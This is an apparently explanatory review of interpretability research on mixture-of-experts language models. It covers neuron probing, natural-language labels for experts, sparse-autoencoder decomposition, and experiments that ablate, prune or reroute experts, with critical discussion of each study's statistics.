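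In all 39 comparisons, from OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, the chosen expert had higher novelty than the rejected one, but its lead was smaller alongside the actual experts than alongside substitutes. For example, suppose the chosen and rejected experts have novelties of 0.12 and 0.10 alongside the actual experts, but 0.30 and 0.22 alongside substitutes. The chosen expert's lead is then 0.02 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The router picks experts that suit the token, and they tend to suit it for the same reasons. This makes sense for top-k routing, which scores each expert separately and has no term that rewards a good combination.

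Experts with similar inputs can still do different work. Tian, Xu and Li kept the routing fixed and added each token's experts back one at a time, in order of their scores. The next expert improved the prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 results were inconclusive. Gains were more common in OLMoE (17 of 21 cases) and Mixtral (3 of 3) than in DeepSeek-MoE (4 of 15). They also shrank quickly as lower-scoring experts were added. In OLMoE's last layer, the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091 and the eighth by 0.003.

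## Probing expert neurons and describing experts in words

Two studies from 2026 tried to describe in words what individual experts do, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *The Expert Strikes Back*, from the University of Hamburg, concludes that most experts perform one narrow task that can be described in a single sentence, such as closing brackets in mathematical markup. *RouterInterp* concludes that an expert typically handles several unrelated topics, so a description has to list them. Much of the disagreement comes from the very different ways the two studies tested their descriptions.

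### Finding a concept in a few neurons

The Hamburg researchers began with neurons. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. (This *k* counts neurons and has nothing to do with the *k* of top-k routing.) A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations and tries to tell whether the current token is an example of the concept, say a superscript in a formula. To choose the probe's neurons, the researchers compared each neuron's average activation on tokens with the concept (*y* = 1) and without it (*y* = 0):

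$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron *j*. A neuron that averages 2.1 on superscripts and 0.1 elsewhere has a difference of 2.0, so it ranks above one that averages 0.9 and 0.6. The probe uses the *k* neurons with the largest differences. If one neuron is enough, the model has a neuron that tracks the concept, but if the probe needs 64, the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

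The researchers probed six mixtures and six dense models for 58 concepts. Sixteen were parts of speech, 12 were elements of LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical text), 20 were elements of program code, such as loops and comments, and 10 were simple properties of the text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, then trained the probes on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest. They trained separate probes for every layer of a dense model and every expert of a mixture, and reported only the best result.

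The results are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of a probe's positive answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of positive examples it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Mixtures beat dense models with similar numbers of active parameters on all four kinds of concept. Their lead was largest at *k* = 1, where the best expert often scored almost as well with one neuron as with many. To check whether mixtures simply benefit from storing more parameters, the researchers compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters and seven times as many active ones. OLMoE still did clearly better.

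Scores also rose with routing sparsity. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, had lower scores than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic, as it did in the toy models, and that neurons in very sparse models are nearly monosemantic.

### The benefit of a larger search

Reporting only the best probe favours the model with more neurons. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or 1,048,576 neurons. OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256. With about three times as many neurons, OLMoE is more likely to have one that scores well for any given concept, even if its typical neuron is just as polysemantic.

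The number of separate probes differs even more. OLMoE's score is the best of 1,024 probes, compared with 32 for OLMo-7B. The mixtures' probes also had less data, because the researchers probed each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. This is reasonable, since the expert computes nothing for other tokens, but it makes the scores noisier. An OLMoE expert receives an average of 625 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 156 for testing.

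Noise raises the best of many scores. Suppose every probe in every model were really right 80 per cent of the time. Luck alone would then give roughly these results:

| Model | Share of experts active | Probes per concept | Average number of test tokens | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
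| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

The calculation treats the probes as independent, which probably exaggerates the effect. Even so, luck could produce both an advantage for mixtures and a rise with routing sparsity. The paper mentions no separate set of tokens for choosing the best expert, so the researchers probably chose it using the same test scores they reported.

Filtering can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. If a share *p* of the examples is positive, a probe that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its score is

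$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 on balanced data. If the router sends an expert mostly superscripts, so that 90 per cent of its tokens are positive, the same probe scores 0.95. The higher score would reflect how the router selects tokens, not what any neuron in the expert detects. The paper does not mention rebalancing the data after filtering.

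One chart in its appendices counts the experts in each layer that score within 95 per cent of the best one, which helps to show whether a top score is isolated. But the researchers did not give the dense models an equal number of candidates, for instance by dividing their layers into expert-sized groups of neurons and testing each group on a similarly small sample. A simpler check would be to choose the best expert on half of the test tokens and report its score on the other half. Until someone does this, the size of the mixtures' advantage remains uncertain.

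A high score at *k* = 1 also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because the neuron may respond even more strongly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a clear case of this in dense models. They looked for neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons their probes selected were more active on a random example of the phrase than on a random other example 98.8 per cent of the time. Yet the text that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase.

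On this stricter test, the neurons of Google's mixture Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched their phrase 20.1 per cent of the time. This supports the claim that mixtures have more neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that this may be because mixtures have so many neurons, in which case the average neuron need not be any cleaner.

### A one-sentence label for each expert

The Hamburg researchers reasoned that if an expert's neurons mostly have one meaning each, and the router sends the expert only a restricted range of tokens, then the expert as a whole should have a job that people can describe. They labelled experts in four steps:

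1. Run two million tokens from the Pile through the model, in snippets of 32 tokens.
2. For each expert, find the 40 snippets in which it makes its largest single contribution to the residual stream, measured as $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$, its router weight times the length of its output.
3. Show 20 of these snippets to a language model, together with the tokens that the expert promotes most strongly at its peaks, and ask for a label of 3 to 12 words.
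4. Give the label to a second language model with 10 of the remaining snippets and 10 from other experts in the same layer, and ask which ones fit.

Ranking by contribution avoids snippets where the router chose the expert but the expert added almost nothing. The researchers applied the method to eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and many of Qwen's scored above 0.9.

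Some labels are very narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored 1.0. Another OLMoE expert promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "dungeon", and its label scored 0.82. An expert in Qwen responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

Other labels are so general that they hardly distinguish one expert from another. In the earliest ERNIE layer that the researchers labelled, more than a third of the 64 labels refer to pieces of words. One expert handles "mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns", and another "mid-word tokens within proper nouns, scientific terms, and specialized identifiers". A label that fits every snippet still scores 0.67 in this test, because half the snippets are positive.

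The researchers also examined five labels that failed. One described an expert as promoting verbs of achievement, after the language model was shown words such as "defeat" and "prevail". The expert also responded to many ordinary verbs, so the label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1, for a score of 0.18. Another label described an expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the expert's 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The same expert also completed words such as "jungle", file paths and web addresses. This failure seems to come more from the expert having several functions, as *RouterInterp* would predict, than from a badly worded label.

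### Triggers and targets

To test whether experts influence the model's predictions as their labels imply, the researchers chose 30 OLMoE experts at random from three layers. They used a language model to write 20 sentences to match each label. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

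They measured the expert's influence by direct logit attribution. A transformer rescales its final hidden state and multiplies it by a vector for each item in the vocabulary to get the scores for the next token. Because the final hidden state is a sum of everything the layers have added, each expert's part of the score can be worked out separately:

$$A_{v \to t} = \tilde{v} \cdot w_t$$

Here *v* is the expert's weighted output, $\tilde{v}$ is the same vector after the final rescaling, and $w_t$ is the vector for the target token. With $\tilde{v}$ = (0.3, −0.1) and $w_t$ = (3, 1), the expert adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the target's score. The result is approximate because researchers have to treat the rescaling as fixed, although it depends on the whole hidden state. It also leaves out any effect the expert has through later layers.

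In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest. The top eight is an easy standard, because OLMoE runs only eight experts on each token. The labelled expert did not run in 80 per cent of cases on sentences for other experts in the same layer. The researchers cite this as a sign of selectivity, but an average OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5 per cent of tokens. The contrast between matching and non-matching sentences still supports the labels. The researchers call this causal evidence, but they did not remove any experts to see whether the predictions changed.

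### Several unrelated topics in one expert

*RouterInterp* argues that most experts must handle several narrow topics, because text contains far more of these topics than a layer has experts. An expert could cover a broad domain by handling related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. The paper uses the term "superposed specialisation" for an expert that handles unrelated topics instead, by analogy with the superposition of concept features.

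The measurement on gpt-oss-20b, in which an expert's 20 most predictive concept features fell into an average of 11.3 groups by meaning, had almost the same result on OLMoE, where the average was 10.8. The figure for random assignment follows from choosing 20 times among 50 groups of equal size:

$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

Real experts therefore fall between random assignment and a perfectly coherent expert, which would cover a single group, but they are somewhat closer to random. Both baselines are imperfect. With about 50 groups, drug names and anatomy might well fall into different ones, so even a purely medical expert could appear to cover several topics. If some groups are much larger than others, random choices would cover fewer than 16.6 groups, and real experts would look even less coherent by comparison. Counting the groups covered by features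 known to come from a single field would make the results easier to interpret.

The routers appear to use many concepts at once. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier given only each token's most active concept feature predicted the router's choices with a score of 0.28. With 128 features per token, the score was 0.79.

### Descriptions built from concept features

The paper's own method, also called RouterInterp, lists an expert's topics before trying to describe it. The researchers estimate how much each concept feature from a sparse autoencoder adds to the expert's routing margin,

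$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i(x)$ is the *k*-th highest score among the other experts. The contribution of concept feature *f* is approximately

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's strength, $d_f$ is its direction, and the gradient $\nabla_x m_i$ shows how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. If a feature has a strength of 2 and moving one unit along its direction raises the margin by 0.2, it contributes 0.4. If the margin is 0.3, the expert would probably not have been selected without that feature.

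For each expert, the researchers keep the 45 features whose contributions are most specific to the tokens it receives, and they assign each feature to at most one expert. For each feature, a language model then reads two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the expert runs and one where it doesn't. It compares the two sets to describe when the router selects the expert.

The researchers picked expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random. Its description covers bruises and other injuries, program code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert responds to C++ preprocessor commands and to herbs and spices.

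To test the descriptions, the researchers gave a second language model 100 passages for each expert and asked it to identify the 15 that contained tokens the expert had received. They tested the Hamburg method in the same way.

| Basis of the prediction | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| A list of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Hamburg method | 0.31 | 0.38 |
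| RouterInterp | 0.60 | 0.49 |

RouterInterp scored highest in every layer the researchers reported for this comparison. The concept features seem to explain its higher scores. On gpt-oss-20b, the score was 0.42 when the language model wrote its description from whole passages in which the expert was active, without grouping them by feature. On the same model, RouterInterp's advantage over token lists was 57 per cent in the *RouterInterp* conference abstract and about 65 per cent in the October version.

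The descriptions are still far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, so it would find about 10 of the 15 passages and also pick out about 11 wrong ones. A long enough list of topics becomes as hard to use as the routing record it is meant to explain, and longer descriptions helped only a little. Going from 25 to 45 features per expert added about 90 tokens to the text and 0.03 to the score.

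In a small check, two people and the language model judged whether each of 150 passages fit a description. The model agreed with a person 86 per cent of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. The model is therefore a fair substitute for a human judge, though the two people's disagreement suggests that these judgements are partly a matter of opinion.

### Why the Hamburg labels score 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in the other

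The balance of examples explains part of the drop. By the formula above, always answering "active" scores 0.67 when half of the examples are positive but only 0.26 when 15 per cent are. The balance matters for good labels too. Suppose a label leads the judge to accept 80 per cent of positive passages and 20 per cent of negative ones:

| Test | Positives found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
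| 10 positive, 10 negative | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 15 positive, 85 negative | 12 | 17 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The label is equally good in both tests, but its score falls from 0.80 to 0.55. The 15 per cent rate is more realistic, because the router in either model selects each expert for an average of 12.5 per cent of tokens.

The rest of the drop comes mainly from the choice of passages. The Hamburg researchers tested labels on the snippets in which an expert's contribution was largest, while *RouterInterp* used any passage that contained a token the expert had received. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar contrast in the single neurons of a dense model. The neurons' strongest activations were about as coherent as those of learned concept features, but coherence fell noticeably when they sampled the neurons' whole range. *RouterInterp* also used a stricter judge, which rejected passages that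 shared only a word with the description. For 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts, the Hamburg method's labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

The Hamburg scores therefore show that short labels describe an expert's strongest outputs well, but the *RouterInterp* scores show that such labels are poor predictors of when the expert runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Hamburg method, which selects its examples by the expert's output rather than by what caused the router to select that expert.

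### What an expert writes and why the router chooses it

The Hamburg researchers measured both sides separately for OLMoE. They sorted the vocabulary into groups of similar tokens, and for each expert calculated how its share of each group differed from the layer's average. They did this once for the tokens an expert received and once for those it promoted. A score of 0 means the expert matches the average, and 1 means there is no overlap. With 5,000 groups, three of the experts scored as follows:

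| Expert | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The role-playing expert promotes game terms, but it receives mostly common words such as "and" and "of" from passages about games. Its input looks ordinary only because the measure ignores context, which is available to the router in the hidden state. The expert for names, by contrast, receives distinctive inputs but promotes a wide variety of word fragments.

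The researchers also found that in OLMoE's late layers, scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. They take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad domains. But some of the increase is to be expected even if experts do cover broad domains, because dividing a group can reveal differences within it but cannot hide differences between groups.

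Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoid choosing the number of groups in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three mixture layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, each with a dictionary of 1,048,576 concept features. Before the autoencoder drops weak features, the activation of feature *i* is a linear function of the layer's output, so it divides exactly among the experts:

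$$f_i = \sum_{j \in T} g_j\,(e_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction the autoencoder reads for the feature, $u_j$ is the output of expert *j*, and $b_i$ is a constant. If an expert has a router weight of 0.2 and its output measures 15 along the direction for Java imports, it adds 3.0 to that feature. An expert with a weight of 0.3 whose output measures 1 adds only 0.3, despite its larger weight.

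Contributions to a feature were usually concentrated in one or two experts. In layer 30, the top contributing expert supplied an average of 51 per cent of an active feature, while the largest router weight averaged 23 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the contributions over a large body of text. In each layer, 57 to 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85 to 93 per cent had one or two.

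They then had a language model describe up to 2,000 features from each expert's set in layer 30, and checked how many fitted the expert's apparent theme:

| Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

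These experts look far more coherent than those in *RouterInterp*, but Zhuo and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and they also describe an expert with two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical exercise. When a language model grouped all 128 experts by label, 28 went under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning, while 21 dealt with the form of the text, such as punctuation and document structure.

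The greater coherence may arise partly because the sample counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active. An expert with thousands of rare Java features and a few very common punctuation features would look like a Java expert, even if it mostly processed punctuation. The size of the dictionary could matter too, since a million features allow very fine distinctions, each of which may concern only one expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts may need to cover fewer topics. Applying both methods to the same layer would show whether experts' outputs really concern fewer subjects than the inputs routed to them.

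### Dictionaries for single experts

If experts produce different outputs, information about which expert ran should help an autoencoder reconstruct that expert's output. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tested this on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They gave each of the 128 routed experts its own small dictionary of 512 concept features and used it only when that expert ran. After training on ten million tokens, these dictionaries explained 51.8 per cent of the variation in the experts' outputs.

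In three comparisons, the dictionaries did not correspond to particular experts. Dictionaries assigned by an expert's rank in the router's scores explained 48.1 per cent with the same total number of features and 45.8 per cent with the same number available per token. When Bistras and Johnson shuffled the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every text, the figure dropped to 38.7 per cent.

Some of the advantage comes from the architecture. Each expert in this model has 704 neurons, so its outputs can vary in at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 dimensions, and a dictionary for that expert needs to cover only those. The same constraint may help explain why Zhuo and colleagues found so many features with a single dominant expert. Bistras and Johnson have not tested whether people can interpret the features.

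Some learned dictionaries may be less useful for large mixtures. A transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, predicts a layer's output from its input using a sparse set of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one on a layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The layer already has 131,584 neurons, half the number of features in a typical transcoder. Only 25.6 per cent of the neurons had a closely matching feature in the transcoder. They advise against using transcoders on mixtures, because a dictionary not much larger than the layer may only be an imperfect copy of its neurons. For neurons at least, this agrees with the Hamburg researchers' view that analysts can often work with the parts a mixture already has.

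### Tracing a prediction through the experts

In a preliminary study, Shabalin and Piotrowski also built attribution graphs for 23 short prompts on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has one shared expert and 128 routed experts in each of its 30 layers. An attribution graph traces one prediction back through the network, with neurons as nodes and estimated influences as links. For each expert, they added up the influence of its neurons.

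Influence was very unequal across experts, with an average Gini index of 0.92. The index is 0 if all experts have the same influence and close to 1 if one expert has nearly all of it. It would have averaged 0.62 if the eight active experts at each token had equal influence. One or two routed experts usually held most of the routed experts' influence in a layer. In a handful of graphs from two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons of a layer's dominant expert often responded to similar themes.

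However, in most layers of Gemma 4 the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts together, and in the last five layers no routed neurons were important enough to stay in the graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski say this could be due to a flaw in how they construct the graphs, or routed experts may matter less in some layers. In the graphs they inspected by hand, the shared expert's neurons were largely polysemantic. OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B have no shared experts, so most of the evidence that experts have describable roles comes from models without one.

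## Removing experts to test what they do

To find out whether a model depends on an expert, researchers have to change the model and measure its performance again. They switch experts off, keep only the ones that a task seems to use, adjust the router's scores, or send a token to different experts. These tests are necessary because even an accurate description of an expert doesn't show that the model depends on it. The trigger-and-target test in *The Expert Strikes Back*, for example, measured what experts contributed to a prediction but removed none of them.

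### Taking part in a task and being dedicated to it

Suppose a model scores 80 on code and 75 on history questions, and researchers remove ten experts that run mostly on code. The new scores could support quite different conclusions:

| Code | History | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74 | The experts matter for code and hardly at all for history |
| 60 | 55 | The experts take part in both tasks |
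| 79 | 75 | The model can manage both tasks without them |

Testing only on code would not distinguish the first two rows. Even the result in the first row would not prove that the experts are dedicated to code, because they might also matter for some third task. This is plausible because *RouterInterp* found that the concept features that predict an expert's selection usually cover about 11 unrelated groups. The researchers would also need to remove ten random experts for comparison, in case removing any ten does the same damage.

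The result in the last row has two possible explanations. The ten experts may be redundant, with the other active experts already doing the same work. Or the rest of the model may compensate for their removal, because the router picks the experts with the next-highest scores and later layers can correct some of the errors.

### Switching off experts at single tokens

Dai and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2024. They disabled each token's highest-ranked experts and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more in their model than in an older design, which they took as a sign that their experts were less redundant.

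Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 positions in Wikipedia text, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as how often each expert runs. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and measured the change in loss, then did the same for the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic predicted which experts matter, removing the top-ranked expert would increase the loss more.

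Four statistics, each tested in five layers of each model, showed no reliable difference in any of the 60 comparisons. Even the router's weight for the token predicted the damage from removing an expert only in OLMoE's last layer. A sample of 200 positions could easily miss small effects, but an analyst should not rely on these statistics to identify which active expert matters most for a token.

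In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues also removed up to seven of a token's eight active experts in one layer, starting with the highest-weighted. In the five early and middle layers they tested, removing seven lowered the probability of the correct next token by less than 8 per cent on average. In the last layer, removing two lowered it by 14 per cent and removing seven by 35 per cent. This is consistent with later layers compensating for the removed experts, since the last layer has none after it.

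### One expert in place of six

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) kept only the routed expert with the highest weight. Their main model was DeepSeekMoE, which has two shared experts and runs six of 64 routed experts on each token. With one routed expert instead of six, perplexity rose by only 5 per cent on English, French and code.

They also read the output of single experts with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into a prediction as if it were the final one. They added only the top expert's output to the residual stream and decoded the sum. The predicted token was usually the same as with all six experts, and the two hidden states had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 (1 means the same direction).

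The similarity between the two hidden states is weak evidence, because both contain the same residual stream. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, the top expert alone would add a vector of length 1, and all six experts together would add a different vector of length 1, with all three vectors at right angles to one another. The two sums then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, even though the similarity between the added vectors is 0. Decoding the residual stream with no expert output added would have been a useful control.

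The small rise in perplexity is better evidence, but it may not hold for other models. When Tian, Xu and Li added experts back one at a time, the extra experts helped much less often in DeepSeek-MoE than in OLMoE. They also trained models that used one or two experts per token, and the models that used two did better in all three pairs of runs.

### Removing half of a model's experts

Pruning deletes experts permanently, usually to save memory. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, ran sample texts through a model and scored each expert by its average contribution when active:

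$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\|E_j(x)\|$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of tokens on which expert *j* ran. An expert that runs rarely but contributes a lot when it does gets a high score. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the experts in every layer without any further training. For their two largest models, the sample texts included code, tool calls and records of an AI system fixing software. The results, in per cent, were:

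| Test | Kimi K2, before | Kimi K2, after | Qwen3-Coder-480B, before | Qwen3-Coder-480B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Fixing real software | 55.4 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 16.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 69.2 |

Removing half of Kimi K2's experts had little effect on its performance on code, but the pruned model lost 14 points on multiple-choice questions and more than half of its score on longer tool use. Someone who tested only code would have wrongly concluded that the removed experts do nothing important.

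It mattered a great deal which experts were deleted. When Lasby and colleagues deleted the experts that ran least often, Qwen3-Coder's score for writing code fell from 63.6 to 1.0. Coding ability also collapsed when they chose which experts to delete by scoring them on general web text instead of code, and some of the pruned models no longer wrote coherent text.

These results conflict with Engmann and colleagues' suggestion that pruning works because almost any choice of experts is harmless in the early and middle layers. Their tests changed one layer at one position, while pruning changes every layer at every position, so small errors can build up as the model generates text.

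### Which experts a coding model needs

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, compared several ways of choosing which half of the experts to keep in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. One of them was a direct test of dedication. For each expert, Jha computed the average contribution per token, *F*, on mostly code-related text and on general text, and ranked the experts by the ratio

$$\frac{F(\text{code})}{F(\text{general})}$$

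Keeping the experts with the highest ratios should produce a good coding model if coding depends mainly on specialists. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python tasks.

| Experts kept | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Half, by the score of Lasby and colleagues | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Half, by total router weight | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Half, by the ratio of code to general text | 20.1 | 64.0 |
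| Half, at random | 31.1 | 9.1 |

On Qwen3.6, keeping the most code-specific half of the experts worked worse than keeping a random half. Selecting by the ratio removes experts that contribute about equally to all kinds of text, and Jha argues that these do work every input needs, such as handling syntax and formatting. The ratio also ignores the size of a contribution, so it keeps experts that add almost nothing on code if they add even less on general text. Taking size into account helped, but not enough to match the score of Lasby and colleagues. With a quarter of the experts, the model solved 47.0 per cent of the problems when they were chosen by a score combining size and ratio, and 78.7 per cent when they were chosen by the score of Lasby and colleagues. A coding model therefore depends heavily on experts that are not dedicated to coding.

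As with Kimi K2, removing experts mostly harmed performance outside the target task. Removing half of Qwen3.6's experts, chosen by Lasby and colleagues' score, raised perplexity from 5.38 to 5.49 on code but from 5.20 to 12.00 on general chat. The good result on code also depended partly on the benchmark, since the same model's score fell from 77.2 to 72.8 on MBPP+, a larger set of Python problems.

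Perplexity can also miss a serious failure. The random half of Qwen3.6 had a lower perplexity on code than the full model (4.82 against 5.38) but solved far fewer problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a correct text, whereas a model writing a program has to continue from its own mistakes. The small changes in loss and perplexity that Engmann and colleagues and *MoE Lens* report could therefore hide larger declines in what the models can do.

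Jha also found that the full model uses many experts it can do without. When the full Qwen3.6 processed its own solutions, about half of the router's weight went to experts that were missing from the version with a quarter of the experts. That version still solved 78.7 per cent of HumanEval+. In the full model, the missing experts had received only 1.0 percentage point more of the router's weight on the problems the smaller version failed than on those it solved. This suggests that the failures came from a general loss of capacity rather than from deleting the one expert that a particular problem needed.

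Retraining the router and other parts of this version, but not the remaining routed experts, raised its score to 84.1, recovering about half of what it had lost relative to the full model. A model can therefore compensate more fully for removed experts after some retraining.

The importance of a single expert is hard to measure by removing experts. Jha switched off random halves of Qwen3.6's experts in 2,000 pairs of runs and estimated each expert's importance from the changes in loss. To check the estimates, Jha split the data in two and used each part to pick the 64 most important of the 256 experts in each layer. The two lists for a layer shared 16.7 experts on average, and chance alone would give 64 × 64/256 = 16.

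### Domain experts and driver experts

Instead of deleting experts, researchers can change how strongly the router favours them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguished two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Domain experts run often and with a clear-cut router weight on one kind of text. Driver experts are those for which a small change to the router's scores changes the model's predictions most. The researchers multiplied the scores of one group or the other by a factor such as 0.8 and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost:

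| Experts with lower scores | Recognising emotions in dialogue | School maths | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 5.5–7.3 | 0.8–3.3 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Driver experts | 8.3–11.0 | 4.9–8.8 | 0.6–1.0 |

These drops show that both groups take part in the tasks, but not that the domain experts are dedicated to their domains. Hu and colleagues did not report how weakening the emotion experts affects maths, or how weakening random experts affects performance. They also scored domain experts on one domain at a time, so an expert that is active on every kind of text would score highly in all of them. They selected the driver experts because the output is sensitive to them, so weakening those experts would be expected to do more damage.

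Multiplying the scores by a factor such as 1.2 instead improved accuracy in all three models. But in every model, raising domain experts and raising driver experts gave maths results that were identical to four decimal places. This looks like an error, since lowering the two groups gave different results. The method is also flawed because multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it.

### Experts for languages

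In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this flaw by adding to the scores instead of multiplying them. They looked for experts that ran much more often on maths, medical text or non-English text than on general English text. When they required a difference of at least 30 percentage points, no expert in any of four models was both a language expert and a maths or medicine expert.

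They then suppressed experts in different layers. The models could do without many language experts in the middle layers, and without maths or medicine experts in the early and late layers. Performance dropped sharply when language experts were suppressed in the early and late layers, or maths or medicine experts in the middle layers. This suggests that early and late layers handle the particular language, while middle layers do work that languages share. But the test questions were in many languages and also required maths or medical knowledge, so these drops can't show whether the language experts are dedicated to language. Suppressing the language experts on maths questions in English would be a better test.

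Strengthening experts gave more precise results. The researchers used English problems to identify maths experts, then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the models solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B (22 experts), from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE (12 experts) and from 68.9 to 71.5 in gpt-oss-20b (9 experts). On medical questions the gains were 0.7 to 1.0 points.

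The gains are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the layers, threshold and strength of the change for each model, which makes an improvement easier to find. Still, the gains support the idea that experts identified in English are also useful in other languages, and that the router sometimes fails to select them.

### Forcing a different route

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the router's choices more directly. They took a model's correct solutions to hard maths problems and, at each token, compared the set of experts the router chose with 32 alternative sets of the same size. They created each alternative by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and picking the new top *k*. They changed one layer at a time and measured the probability of the solution's next token.

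They then sorted the tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes. These are the percentages for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Router's choice is the best of the 33 | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
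| Probability with the best choice | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |

For almost four in five tokens, the model would predict the right token with most of the alternative sets of experts. So a record of which experts ran on such a token doesn't show that the model needed those experts.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens, because its choice was the best one less often than the 1 in 33 (3.0 per cent) expected by chance. This comparison is harsher than it looks, since the alternatives are random variations on the router's own choice. Some will be better and some worse, and the best of the 33 will nearly always be a variation. The router's choice was among the top ten for 37 per cent of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30 per cent expected by chance. The researchers also picked the best route using the next token, which the router doesn't have.

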